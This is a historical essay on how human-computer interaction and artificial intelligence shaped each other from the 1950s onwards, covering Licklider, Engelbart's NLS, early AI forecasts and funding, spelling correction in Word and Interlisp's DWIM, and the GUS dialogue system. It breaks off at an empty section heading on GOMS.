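# How Human-Computer Interaction and Artificial Intelligence Shaped Each Other, 1950s to 2026

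## What the two fields study and where they differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines to do tasks that take intelligence when people do them. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers. Both fields developed alongside the digital computer from the 1950s onwards. Their researchers have competed for money and students, borrowed one another's ideas, and disagreed about whether a computer should act for its user or stay under the user's direct control.

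Spelling correction illustrates the difference. An AI researcher wants a program that can work out which word the writer meant, while an HCI researcher asks whether the writer will notice a correction, trust it, and be able to reverse a wrong one easily. A good spelling corrector needs both kinds of work, but the people who do them have usually come from different disciplines and judged their results by different standards.

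### Aims, methods and measures of success

In the *Communications of the ACM* column "There Was No 'First AI Winter'", the historian of computing Thomas Haigh gives AI two aims. The conceptual aim is to uncover and reproduce the processes behind human thought. The practical aim is to program computers to do tasks that people can do and computers cannot yet. Most of the founders came from mathematics. John McCarthy, who used the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 call for a workshop, was a mathematician and logician, and Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky also began as mathematicians. Universities had no computer science departments until the mid-1960s, and as late as 1970 Terry Winograd wrote a landmark AI thesis for a degree in mathematics. McCarthy recalled that the founders looked at human behaviour only for clues to useful methods, and that AI began as "a branch of computer science and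 not as a branch of psychology". He named two exceptions, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied how people think.

Early AI researchers typically chose a problem with exact rules, such as proving a theorem or playing chess, and counted the work a success if their program solved it. Jonathan Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, traces this preference to the founders' training in mathematics. Because mathematicians derive a great deal by applying a few rules repeatedly, he argues, they easily took skill at applying rules for intelligence in general. Grudin trained as a psychologist and made his career in HCI, so he is describing AI from outside the field. But his account fits the choice of early problems, and it helps explain why success at chess or logic encouraged such bold forecasts about everything else.

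HCI grew out of psychology and human factors, an older discipline that fits machines and jobs to human abilities. Human factors goes back to studies of factory work before the First World War, and it became more urgent in the Second, when badly designed aircraft controls led to deaths. The first papers on using computers came from this tradition. In 1959 the British researcher Brian Shackel published "Ergonomics for a Computer", about redesigning an operator's console. SIGCHI, the ACM's special interest group for the field, defines HCI more broadly as the design, evaluation and building of interactive systems for people to use, along with the study of the major phenomena around them. *What is (H)CI* (Agarwal, Forghani and colleagues, 2026) repeats this definition.

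HCI researchers typically study a system by watching people use it. They count errors, time tasks, measure how quickly newcomers learn the system and how much they remember later, and ask whether they liked it. They work this way because they believe nobody can derive a good interface from formal rules, so designers have to test their designs on people early and often.

In the 1990s, for example, the Microsoft Word team gave a small group of volunteers a version of the program that logged the commands they used but not what they wrote, and collected the logs a few weeks later. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Microsoft Office at the time, describes this in *036. Fancy Wizard and Red Squiggles*, a chapter of his memoir, Hardcore Software. The team learned that when people accepted a suggested spelling, it was consistently one of the first on the list. It also learned that a box announcing the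 end of the spelling check had interrupted people thousands of times to no purpose. The sample was small, but the team would not have learned either fact by improving the dictionary.

The fields also differed in their funding and hardware. AI researchers needed the most powerful computers they could get, and governments, above all the American military, paid for them and could wait years for results. HCI researchers of the kind Grudin describes worked on machines that many people could soon afford, often for companies with a product to sell. As hardware became cheaper, AI researchers could run the same large computations for less money, while HCI researchers got more computing power at the same low price. Grudin thought this gap was closing by 2009 because machine learning, in which programs improve from data, had begun to run on ordinary personal computers.

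### Four strands of research on people and computers

HCI in the broad sense covers several research communities that had little contact with each other. Jonathan Grudin (2012), in *A Moving Target*, connects three of them with the three jobs around an early computer. Human factors researchers studied the operators, who loaded the cards and tapes and watched the lights. Researchers in management information systems, a business school discipline, studied the managers, who chose the computations and read the printouts. Computer scientists took an interest in the programmers, who wrote the instructions. A fourth community, library and information science, grew out of organising and retrieving documents, at first mostly for specialists such as scientists and engineers.

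CHI (computer-human interaction) is the strand of HCI that developed within computer science. The name refers to the main HCI conference, which first met under it in 1983, and by extension to the community around SIGCHI, which ACM members formed in 1982. Psychologists dominated the first meetings and focused on people who used computers hands-on, by choice and with little training.

The four communities did not share a vocabulary. In management information systems, a "user" could be someone whose only contact with the computer was a printed report. In CHI, a user always worked directly with the computer, and "operator", the normal word in human factors, sounded demeaning. CHI researchers used "implementation" to mean writing the software, while their colleagues in business schools used it to mean bringing the software into use across an organisation. Grudin's survey *Information Science and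 Human-Computer Interaction* finds that the strands within human factors, management and computer science mingled less than one might have expected, partly because of such misunderstandings.

Most of HCI's contact with AI is through CHI, because CHI and AI have shared computer science departments, curricula and often students. Human factors also has a connection to AI, through government. Government agencies and armed forces bought many of the early AI products, and their staff had to use them, so the American and British governments paid human factors researchers to study speech systems and expert systems (programs that apply rules gathered from specialists).

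### Use by choice, and money that comes and goes

Discretionary use is computer use that a person chooses rather than use that a job requires. In Grudin's example, a reservation clerk must use the airline's system, while a traveller booking a flight can go to another website or call. Similarly, a typist has to put up with whatever spelling corrector the employer installs, but someone writing a novel at home can turn it off.

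Most cases fall between the two, and they can shift over time. Word processors began as an alternative to the typewriter and later became a requirement of many jobs. Users can also gain discretion, as military officers did when they began using computers themselves. They had liked the idea of computers that understood speech, but Kenneth Forbus, an AI researcher who built systems for them, reported in 2003 that they generally refused to use anything that required speech recognition.

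Whether people choose to use a system affects how researchers study it. A paid volunteer in a laboratory follows instructions for a reward, much as an employee does, so a controlled experiment is a reasonable model of a clerk at a terminal but a poorer model of somebody who can stop using the system. Saving a few seconds on a call that telephone order staff repeat all day can justify a formal experiment with careful statistics. A company selling to the public often needs only to watch a few people try a product and remove the obvious obstacles. CHI researchers moved towards these quicker tests, and colleagues in the other strands sometimes doubted that this was research.

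AI, by contrast, has depended on a small number of rich sponsors. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and belief in it fall after promises go unmet. The phrase dates from 1984, when Minsky and Roger Schank, another AI researcher, warned an AI conference that excitement about the field had run out of control and that a collapse would follow. Winters affect some kinds of work more than others. A spelling checker needs little more than a dictionary, and software companies could sell one as a separate product, sometimes for as much as the word processor itself. Speech-understanding programs had no such market and depended on grants. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the American defence department's research funder, ended its large speech-understanding programme in 1975.

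Historians agree that an AI winter began in the late 1980s, but they dispute whether there was an earlier one in the 1970s. Haigh's sequel to his column, also in Communications of the ACM, describes a government-funded bubble in expert systems that burst and led to a two-decade slump. The usual account also has a first winter from about 1974 to 1980, after ARPA's cuts and a hostile 1973 British report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Haigh instead points to the growth of the ACM's special interest group for AI. It had 1,241 members in 1973, roughly twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, when one ACM member in eleven belonged to it.

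These figures show that interest in AI kept growing, which is hard to reconcile with a general retreat. They do not measure funding, though, and Haigh acknowledges that the few famous laboratories with large ARPA contracts may have suffered. The dispute also matters to the history of HCI because Grudin believes HCI gained when AI's funding shrank.

### Augmentation and automation

Augmentation means using computers to extend what a person can do, with the person still doing the work. The word comes from Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, who proposed in 1962 to increase "the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". Automation means handing a task, or part of one, to a machine.

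Word has corrected spelling in both ways. The Microsoft programmer Raymond Chen recalls in The Old New Thing's *In memory of the man who put red and green squiggles* (2026) that in early versions, the writer started a check, waited, and then went through the doubtful words one at a time. The 1995 version checked in the background, during pauses in typing, and drew a wavy red line under any word it did not recognise. Right-clicking the word brought up a few likely replacements. The program finds the error and proposes a fix, but the writer decides, so this is augmentation. AutoCorrect, added one version earlier, makes the change without asking. If someone types "teh" and presses the space bar, it replaces the word with "the".

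AutoCorrect did not need a major advance in AI. Microsoft Word already had a little-used feature that expanded a short phrase into a longer one when the writer pressed F3. A young member of the team saw that the space bar could trigger the expansion instead, and that Microsoft could fill the list in advance with common typing errors. The hard part was deciding when to leave the text alone. A rule that changes "THis" to "This" would also change "PCs" to "Pcs", so the team held that correction back for a version until it had a solution. Excel's developers resisted automatic correction of formulas, where a wrong guess could change a result.

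Sinofsky concluded that a wrong correction annoyed people far more than an error left for them to fix. Marking words also annoyed people, some of whom wrote to Bill Gates to complain that Word had underlined their surnames. This account is a manager's recollection, not a measurement, but the design decisions support it.

The same contrast applies to how a team begins. User-centred design starts from what users need and can do, and tests the design with them. At the 1983 CHI conference, John Gould and Clayton Lewis of IBM presented a version based on repeated prototypes. Automation-centred design starts from what the machine can take over and leaves the rest to people. A team working on spelling this way would list the errors a program can fix reliably and leave the writer to fix the rest, including the program's own mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues describe how "user-centred" design later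 broadened into "human-centred" design, which considers people's values and concerns as well as how they handle information on a screen.

Around 1980, "office automation" was a research field with its own conferences and an ACM group. Researchers found the term exciting, but office workers liked it less, and some in the field preferred Engelbart's word, "augmentation". The ACM group dropped "automation" from its name in 1986.

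### Two recurring questions

A question in both fields is whether the person or the program should take the initiative. In 1968, Warren Teitelman added a facility called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", to a version of the programming language Lisp, according to Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual*. Lisp was the favourite language of AI researchers, and DWIM corrected their typing errors while a program ran, so that PRETTYPRNT became PRETTYPRINT and the computation continued. AutoCorrect, which Sinofsky calls "the first do what I mean feature", may have been the first in Office, but DWIM came earlier.

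The Interlisp manual's chapter *DWIM* describes three settings for this error-correction facility. A programmer could switch DWIM off. In "trusting" mode, it made most corrections immediately and reported them. In "cautious" mode, the default, it showed a proposed correction and waited for approval, but usually went ahead if the programmer typed nothing for a set number of seconds. Even in trusting mode, it asked before some riskier repairs, such as reading a stray 9 as a left bracket (the two shared a key). The developers write that DWIM almost never made a wrong correction, though they give no counts, and a programmer could undo a bad change. The same corrector could thus give the programmer more or less control, and its developers had to choose the default. Agarwal and colleagues return to the question of control in systems built on generative AI, and ask whether human participation will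 become optional or even obsolete.

The other question is why the fields stayed apart for so long when both claim Newell and Simon as founders. They wrote one of the first theorem-proving programs and shared the ACM's Turing Award in 1975. They also studied human problem solving, and Newell later helped build models of how people use computers. The separation puzzled Grudin, who spent years as an HCI specialist in AI groups at Wang Laboratories, MIT, the research consortium MCC and Microsoft. He wrote in 2009 that half a century was long enough for a hybrid of the two fields to appear if nothing had pushed them apart.

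## Thinking machines and aids to thinking, 1956 to 1969

### The Dartmouth workshop

In the summer of 1956, a small group of researchers met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for the Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence, named by John McCarthy, then a new assistant professor there. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500. McCarthy had proposed trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. According to Thomas Haigh's *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, the most advanced work that any participant brought was Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs by searching a tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to drop unpromising branches.

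Some thirty years after Dartmouth, McCarthy remarked that AI began as a branch of computer science and not of psychology. He was reviewing *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays by philosophers and social scientists. One contributor had described Dartmouth as a revolt by people dissatisfied with the way scientists studied human behaviour. McCarthy replied that his proposal had not criticised anyone's way of studying behaviour, because he had not thought the subject relevant. He had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to distance the field from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and from its founder, Norbert Wiener.

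McCarthy was writing from memory, and the proposal does not entirely support his account. Its central conjecture, which Dartmouth's *Our Story* reproduces, was that every aspect of learning or intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Producing such descriptions sounds much like psychology. But McCarthy was right about what most of the participants went on to do, which was to write programs and judge them by the problems they solved. None of the aims in the proposal concerned people using computers.

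### Licklider's partnership

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had a different use in mind for the same machines, a partnership with people. The title of his paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) comes from biology, where symbiosis means two unlike organisms living in close dependence, as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it do. He distinguished this partnership from older machinery, which merely extended a worker's arm or eye, and from the large automatic systems of the 1950s. Engineers had tried to automate everything in those systems, fallen short, and left people the functions that proved infeasible to automate. The previous section called this automation-centred design.

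He wanted computers to help quickly with problems that nobody had fully formulated yet. He imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the computers of the time. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, and the commander gets a 20-foot sheet of numbers.

Licklider based his case for closer cooperation between people and computers partly on a record of his own work. He had found no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did while working. He soon cut down the detail because keeping the record was taking too much of his time. He concluded that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well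 people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their figures, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also found, to his embarrassment, that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take.

Licklider's record covers only one researcher, so it can't show how common the pattern is, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate. He did not raise the problem that he had done the work, kept the log and decided which hours counted as preparation. If his figure was right and a machine could take over the whole 85 per cent, he would finish the same thinking in 15 per cent of the time, nearly seven times as fast. That is an upper limit, and probably a high one, because he spent some of those hours telling an assistant how to plot graphs, and somebody has to instruct a machine too.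 Still, the record was a reasonable basis for building something and trying it.

Licklider's proposed division of labour followed from the log. People would set the goals, "at least in the early years", and would form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle situations too unlikely for anyone to have programmed in advance. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot graphs and do the routine work between decisions. It would also make elementary evaluations of suggested courses of action when there was enough basis for statistical analysis. In diagnosis and pattern recognition it would have "a clearly secondary status".

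He listed five things that stood in the way:

- **Speed and cost.** A large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person, so it would have to divide its time among many users. This is time-sharing.
- **Memory hardware.** Storing even a modest share of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at 1960 prices, billions of dollars.
- **Memory organisation.** Programs needed to find an item by name or pattern without searching the whole store. Licklider recommended the "trie", devised by Edward Fredkin, in which the program follows a name letter by letter down a branching structure.
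- **Language.** People give each other goals, while programmers had to give computers every step in order.
- **Displays and controls.** Most computers offered nothing better for conversation than an electric typewriter. Licklider wanted the user and the computer to draw and write on the same surface.

He also discussed speech, arguing that one could hardly take a general away from his work to teach him to type. He thought practical speech recognition might take about five years. This was far too optimistic; fifteen years later, ARPA gave up its large speech programme.

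Licklider thought it quite possible that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of what people considered their own domain, and he conceded the distant future to them rather than argue with AI enthusiasts. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the human-computer partnership and fifteen to use it, though he wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Grudin notes that Simon predicted in the same year that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The two men therefore had much the same date in mind, but they disagreed about whether the years before it were worth planning for.

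### One office pays for both

Licklider soon had money to spend on the idea. By McCarthy's account, he argued on an Air Force advisory board that the military was building huge command systems without supporting the science behind them. ARPA offered to create and fund an office for that science if he would run it. He took over the new Information Processing Techniques Office in late 1962.

The office funded AI on a large scale. McCarthy thought the field would have grown much more slowly in America if its founders had had to win over the physicists, biologists and psychologists on ordinary grant committees. In Europe, he wrote, AI lived on crumbs left by established sciences. Grudin measures the office's support by the budget of Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which began at $14 million for 1963, in 2009 dollars, and rose to more than $20 million a year in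 the late 1960s. But Project MAC ran MIT's time-sharing system as well as supporting Minsky's AI group, and its initials stood for both "multiple-access computer" and "machine-aided cognition". ARPA tied the two kinds of research together so closely that the project's budget is a poor measure of AI funding.

AI researchers wanted interactive computing because they worked by running a program, looking at the result and changing it. McCarthy was one of the first to call for time-sharing, and he invented Lisp to support his AI projects. Haigh concludes that this sort of infrastructure was early AI's biggest contribution to computing. People with no interest in AI wanted interactive computing too. At Dartmouth in the early 1960s, the mathematicians John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz built a time-sharing system and the simple language BASIC so that undergraduates in any subject could use a computer.

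Licklider left in 1964. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, ARPA let its directors choose their own replacements, and he chose Ivan Sutherland, who was 26 and already well known for computer graphics. Sutherland in turn chose Robert Taylor, another psychologist. So AI's main funder in these years was an office run by people who cared a great deal about how a person and a computer work together.

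### Sketchpad

Sutherland owed his reputation to Sketchpad, the drawing program he described in his 1963 doctoral thesis at MIT. He wrote it for the TX-2, a very large experimental computer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Grudin thinks Sutherland could use the machine partly because interest in AI had dipped. Sutherland had studied under Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth participants.

A Sketchpad user held a light pen, which sensed the glow of the screen under its tip, and pressed buttons with the other hand to choose what the pen would do. To draw a line, the user fixed one end and moved the pen, and the line stretched to follow it until another press fixed the other end. The user could then move a corner or delete a side, and the picture changed at once.

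Sketchpad could also adjust a drawing to meet conditions the user set. To draw a regular hexagon, a user could sketch a crooked six-sided figure, require its corners to lie on a circle and its sides to be equal, and let the program shift the lines until both conditions were met. The user could then place many copies of the hexagon in a larger pattern, and any change to the original would appear in every copy.

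Licklider had asked for something like Sketchpad in 1960, when he imagined a user roughing out a table on a screen and the computer tidying it up. Sketchpad also dealt with the language problem he had described, at least for drawings, because the user stated what should be true of the figure and the program worked out how to make it so. Only people with access to the TX-2 could use it, and the machine was impractical for a draughtsman's desk. Still, Grudin judges that Sketchpad influenced the strand of research that became CHI more than any other work of the period.

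### Engelbart's framework

Douglas Engelbart had been thinking along these lines since 1951, when he decided to devote his career to helping people cope with complex and urgent problems. He had been a Navy radar technician, and he pictured himself working with a computer at a large screen. He tells the story in *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, a memoir of the 1980s. After joining the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1957, he looked for allies in established fields, and for a while he hoped to find them in AI. Each time, the people he talked to restated his aims in their own discipline's terms, and the result seemed pallid to him. An information-retrieval researcher lost his temper because Engelbart would not agree that the whole project was information retrieval. Engelbart concluded that he needed his own framework.

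Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the Air Force, began from the observation that nobody tackles a hard problem with bare mental ability. Culture supplies four kinds of help, which he called augmentation means:

- artifacts, the physical objects people use, including those for handling symbols;
- language, the concepts into which people divide the world and the symbols they attach to them;
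- methodology, the procedures and strategies by which they organise their work;
- training, which brings their skill with the other three to the point where it is useful.

Douglas Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person, artifacts, language and methods. Changing one part might require changing the others. He later illustrated this by asking people to write with a brick taped to the pencil. If writing had always been that slow, he argued, books and academic work would have developed differently. By the same reasoning, a faster tool could change how people think, but only if they also learned new methods to go with it.

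Engelbart illustrated the finished system with an architect working at a screen three feet across. On the screen, the architect enters a hillside site, digs an excavation, puts up walls and looks at the result from the road above. The computer, which Engelbart called the "clerk", calculates distances, fetches catalogue data and warns that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but it never proposes a building. The architect's lists and specifications also grow into a linked structure that a client or another architect can explore and annotate.

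To get there, he proposed to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve the next. His group would build tools for programmers, since its members were programmers, and each improvement would help them write the next version. He called this bootstrapping. It allowed work to begin before anybody understood how thinking works, and, as Bardini and Friedewald (2002) point out in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, it produced early results for the military agencies funding the work. But people who test their tools on themselves find out what suits committed experts, and may learn little about what suits anyone else.

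Engelbart struggled at first to find sponsors. Eklund (1994) records in *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* that the American mental health institutes turned him down because they thought Palo Alto was too remote to have the sophisticated programming his work needed. He had a proposal ready when Licklider arrived at ARPA, and he believed Licklider funded it largely because he had promoted symbiosis and would have been embarrassed to refuse. The grant came in early 1963, on the condition that Engelbart use a time-shared computer in Santa Monica, in southern California, rather than his own. He got little done that year. Money from Taylor, who was then at NASA, saved the project.

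The group's most careful experiment compared devices for pointing at things on a screen. The researchers set tasks that resembled their ordinary editing work and measured both the time taken and the penalty for correcting errors. The mouse, a small wooden box on wheels, performed best. The group left the other devices connected for some months so that people could use whichever they preferred, and everyone used the mouse. This was HCI research as the field later understood it, a measured comparison followed by observation of what people chose, although the people choosing were the mouse's own developers.

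Engelbart cared less about making the system easy for beginners. His group built a keyset for the left hand, with five keys that the user pressed in combinations to type letters. Engelbart's children learned the code in under a week. When people told him to make things easy to learn, he thought of tricycles, which need no balancing, and asked how much a few hours of learning to ride a bicycle were worth.

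### Two laboratories near Stanford

McCarthy had moved to Stanford by 1962, a few miles from SRI, and his AI project became the Stanford AI Laboratory in 1966. That year its members began sharing a computer that stayed in service until 1991. SAILDART, an archive of the laboratory's files, lists speech recognition, robotics and computer music among the computer's uses. McCarthy's group and Engelbart's group at SRI had the same main sponsor and fairly similar equipment, but McCarthy's wanted the machine to perform the task, while Engelbart's wanted to help the person at the screen perform it better. The journalist John Markoff reads this difference as a contest between AI and "intelligence augmentation".

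Their institutions differed too, and this probably mattered as much. Stanford founded its computer science department in 1965, so McCarthy's laboratory had an academic discipline around it and a supply of doctoral students. SRI depended on contracts. Its researchers formed small groups for particular projects and then disbanded, an arrangement Engelbart compared to a farmers' market, and a long project with a growing staff did not fit easily. SRI also had its own AI researchers, who were building Shakey, a robot that planned its way through rooms. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A*, the path-finding algorithm that came out of that work.

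### The 1968 demonstration

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated his group's system, NLS (for "online system"), to more than a thousand computer professionals at a conference in San Francisco. He sat at a console on the stage while a projector showed his display on a 20-foot screen. Two microwave links carried pictures from SRI, about 30 miles away, and about seventeen people helped. The demonstration was expensive and risky. Engelbart recalled that his contacts at ARPA and NASA, whose research money he was spending, in effect asked him not to tell them about it.

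For ninety minutes Engelbart used NLS for ordinary work. He typed a shopping list and sorted it into categories. He jumped between linked pieces of text, the technique now called hypertext, and showed how the mouse moved a spot on the screen. Jeff Rulifson, appearing by video from the laboratory, explained the software with diagrams stored in its own documentation. Towards the end Bill Paxton appeared in a corner of the screen, and he and Engelbart worked together from different cities, passing control back and forth. Irby, who was in the audience, was so impressed that he persuaded the group to hire him.

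The demonstration showed that one system could do all this when its makers used it. It could not show whether such a system made people better at solving problems, and the group had not measured that. Haavind (1969), in *Man-Computer 'Partnerships' Explored*, published in the magazine *Electronic Design*, presented the benefit as something the researchers still hoped to show. Engelbart expected others to take up the work within a year. He told Eklund that visitors were amazed but reacted as if they had seen people strap on a device and levitate, which they found very interesting but unrelated to their own future.

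### How Engelbart's laboratory ended

By 1969 Engelbart wanted users outside his own group, and ARPA was building a network that could supply them. In 1967 he had volunteered, to his staff's displeasure, to run the Network Information Center, a reference library for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He hoped that people who came for documents would stay to work together in NLS.

Bardini and Friedewald relate that when Engelbart asked the other ARPA contractors what they wanted from the centre, some saw little need for it and others expected it to lead the whole network. NLS had its own mail and an archive called the Journal, which gathered more than 30,000 entries in five years, but nobody outside the laboratory used either, and simpler mail programs were available. The Computer History Museum, in its obituary of Engelbart, adds that NLS was hard to learn and demanded too much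 of the slow connections of the time, so many people used cruder, faster tools to get the centre's information. In October 1973 Richard Watson, who managed the software work, wrote that the centre had often had to see its users' needs "in NLS terms" and had sometimes failed to meet the real ones.

Engelbart, meanwhile, had begun a social experiment in the laboratory. From January 1972 every member of staff had to join one of four discussion groups and attend for at least two hours a week. Staff soon complained about unclear roles and about Engelbart going off alone to develop ideas. A consultant reported that Engelbart dominated the laboratory more than leaders did in most workplaces. Some of the staff then took a course with Erhard Seminars Training, a self-help organisation, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald, who give this episode a lot of weight, reconstruct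 it from a fictionalised account by Jacques Vallée and interpret it using René Girard's theory of how crowds choose scapegoats. Vallée stood by his story when one of them interviewed him, but it is weaker evidence than the laboratory's own memos, which clearly record the discontent.

Bill English, who had built the mouse and run the technical side of the demonstration, left with Rulifson and others in 1970 and 1971 for the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which Xerox had just founded and funded generously. People joked bitterly that Engelbart ran a training programme for PARC. Internal conflict does not explain these earliest losses, which came before the discussion groups began.

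Relations with ARPA were poor by then. Watson found in early 1972 that network researchers regarded the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke", and he later complained that ARPA gave almost no guidance on what it wanted. Taylor, the laboratory's strongest supporter there, had left in 1969 as the agency was tightening its budget. Bardini and Friedewald write that ARPA ended its funding in 1974. Engelbart recalls in his memoir that ARPA and the Air Force funded the laboratory until 1977, but from 1974 increasingly for work on other people's goals. Both accounts can be right if support for his own programme ended in 1974. Licklider, who had first given Engelbart that support, had returned to head the ARPA office in January 1974, but his part in the decision is unclear.

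Of the three causes, weak demand seems to have done the most damage. It left ARPA with a service that network users did not value, and the quarrels at SRI made it harder to change course. Bardini and Friedewald similarly conclude that methods that succeed in the research phase may fail when the users change. Engelbart's bootstrapping had worked well while the users were the people who wrote the software.

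SRI removed Engelbart as director of his laboratory in 1976. *Augmentation Research Center*, an encyclopedia article, names Bertram Raphael, one of the inventors of A*, as his replacement. Much later, in Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive interview with seminal 1960s computer visionary Doug Engelbart*, Engelbart said that other research groups had reviewed his work and decided that microcomputers or AI could do it better. The interview dates his loss of funding to 1979, two years after SRI sold the project, and he did not say that the reviewers worked on AI. In an earlier memoir, he listed SRI's other researchers as one of seven parties whose expectations clashed, and declined to blame them. Faith in AI may well have hurt the laboratory, and an AI researcher ran it at the end, but by then it had lost its users, much of its staff and ARPA's support for its own aims.

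SRI auctioned NLS in 1977 to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. About twenty staff, including Engelbart, went with it, and the new owners would not let him talk to customers. At PARC, his former colleagues were using what they had learned from NLS to build a system that newcomers could pick up easily, with a mouse and an ordinary keyboard but no keyset.

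## The founding of HCI as a field, 1970 to 1985

### Forecasts of thinking machines

Engelbart's colleagues moved to PARC at a time when prominent AI researchers expected machines to match people within a few years. In 1960, Simon had predicted that they would do so by 1980. In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the war, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines than people could, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human beings far behind. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine before the end of the century.

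In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and have a fight. Once it began to educate itself, it would reach genius level in a few months. Other leading AI researchers expected such a machine by 1985.

Grudin argues that researchers who believed these forecasts had little use for HCI researchers' work at the time on improving screen layouts, command names and text editors, because they expected intelligent machines to solve any remaining interface problems soon. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT gave a related reason for putting speech first. He argued in 1970 that a computer had to understand speech to understand its context, and that computers without this ability would be dangerous and unreliable. Grudin replies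 that lacking this ability does not make a computer dangerous as long as it remains a tool and the person controlling it understands the context.

Grudin says that HCI had trouble competing for money and students against this vision of superhuman machines. As a student in 1970, he found the *Life* article reassuring because such machines seemed to offer a way out of the Cold War. His account is one person's memory, and he names no interface project from these years that lost its funding to AI. But if Minsky was right, a student starting a doctorate on command names in 1970 could expect the subject to be obsolete soon after finishing.

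Some researchers studied computer users in this period, especially programmers. Gerald Weinberg published *The Psychology of Computer Programming* in 1971. Programmers were then the main hands-on users of computers, and most did the work because they enjoyed it, so they were early examples of discretionary users.

### Lighthill and the end of ARPA's speech programme

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, to assess AI. His 1973 report divided the field into practical automation, computer modelling of the brain and behaviour, and the building of robots and general problem solvers, which was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill saw value in the first two parts but little in the third. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". The number of possibilities a program must search grows so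 fast with the size of the problem that a method can work on a small example and fail on a realistic one. Grudin writes that people took the report as so negative that British funding for AI nearly vanished.

In the United States, ARPA started its speech-understanding programme after a study group under Newell reported in 1971, and ended it in 1975. Grudin argues that ARPA made such cuts because its investments in time-sharing and computer networks had been very successful, while its AI projects had not. Historians dispute whether the cuts amounted to a general AI winter, but the cuts did reduce funding for research on conversing with machines in ordinary language, which was supposed to make command names and screen layouts unnecessary.

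### New laboratories and a new conference

Grudin lists six influential HCI laboratories that formed around this time. Four were corporate: Xerox PARC, Bell Labs, and labs at IBM and Digital Equipment. The other two were the Applied Psychology Unit of Britain's Medical Research Council and a lab at the University of California, San Diego, where the cognitive psychologist Donald Norman published interface research in AI journals and conferences. Norman's colleagues helped revive research on neural networks. In 1979, San Diego hosted the first conference on cognitive science, a new discipline that drew on psychology, computer science and AI.

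Grudin thinks HCI's growth and AI's decline were connected. At PARC, though, the dates don't fit a simple shift of money from AI to HCI. Newell proposed a psychology group there in January 1971, four years before ARPA ended the speech programme, and Xerox funded the group because it wanted to sell office machines. It is easier to accept a looser connection, in which companies and students had more reason to work on existing computers once thinking machines no longer seemed imminent.

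Company laboratories supplied much of the early membership of SIGCHI, founded in 1982. More than a thousand people came to the first CHI conference in 1983, according to Grudin's longer history. Most of the psychologists on the programme worked in industry, and Norman led the university group in the early years. The Human Factors Society, which had its own growing group on computer systems, co-sponsored the conference, so the split between CHI and human factors came later.

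### GUS, a travel agent made of frames

PARC also employed AI researchers, and some of them worked with Norman on GUS, a program that acted as a travel agent. A client typed ordinary English, and GUS tried to plan a simple return trip to one city in California. Daniel Bobrow of PARC and his co-authors described it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1977. The paper's first page credits PARC's language-understanding project and lists Norman at San Diego, H. Thompson at Berkeley and Terry Winograd at Stanford among the contributors.

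GUS organised the conversation around frames. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, define a frame as a structure that represents the details of the user's task, made up of slots that each take certain values. A frame for a trip has slots for the destination, the date and the time of travel, and the date can be a smaller frame with its own slots for month and day. The program finds an empty slot, asks about it and fills it with the answer. When it has enough information, it looks up flights in a database and reports the results. The frame also helps it interpret fragments. If the program has just asked for a date and the client types only "the 28th", it can match the number to the right slot.

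This works well when people answer the question they were asked, but they often don't. In the paper's sample conversation, GUS asks what time the client wants to leave, and the client answers that he must be in San Diego before 10 in the morning. A paper form with a blank for the departure time has no place for that answer. The program has to store a limit on the arrival time, recognise that this answers the question about departure, and choose a flight that arrives in time.

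Grudin calls the study elegant and says it identified usability problems and showed how large the challenge was. He suggests it may have added to the chill in AI, since the collaboration broke up afterwards. If travel to one city with a cooperative client was this hard, general conversation was much further away. But the use of frames lasted, and Jurafsky and Martin still describe them as the basis of dialogue systems that help users with a particular task.

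### From problem solving to GOMS

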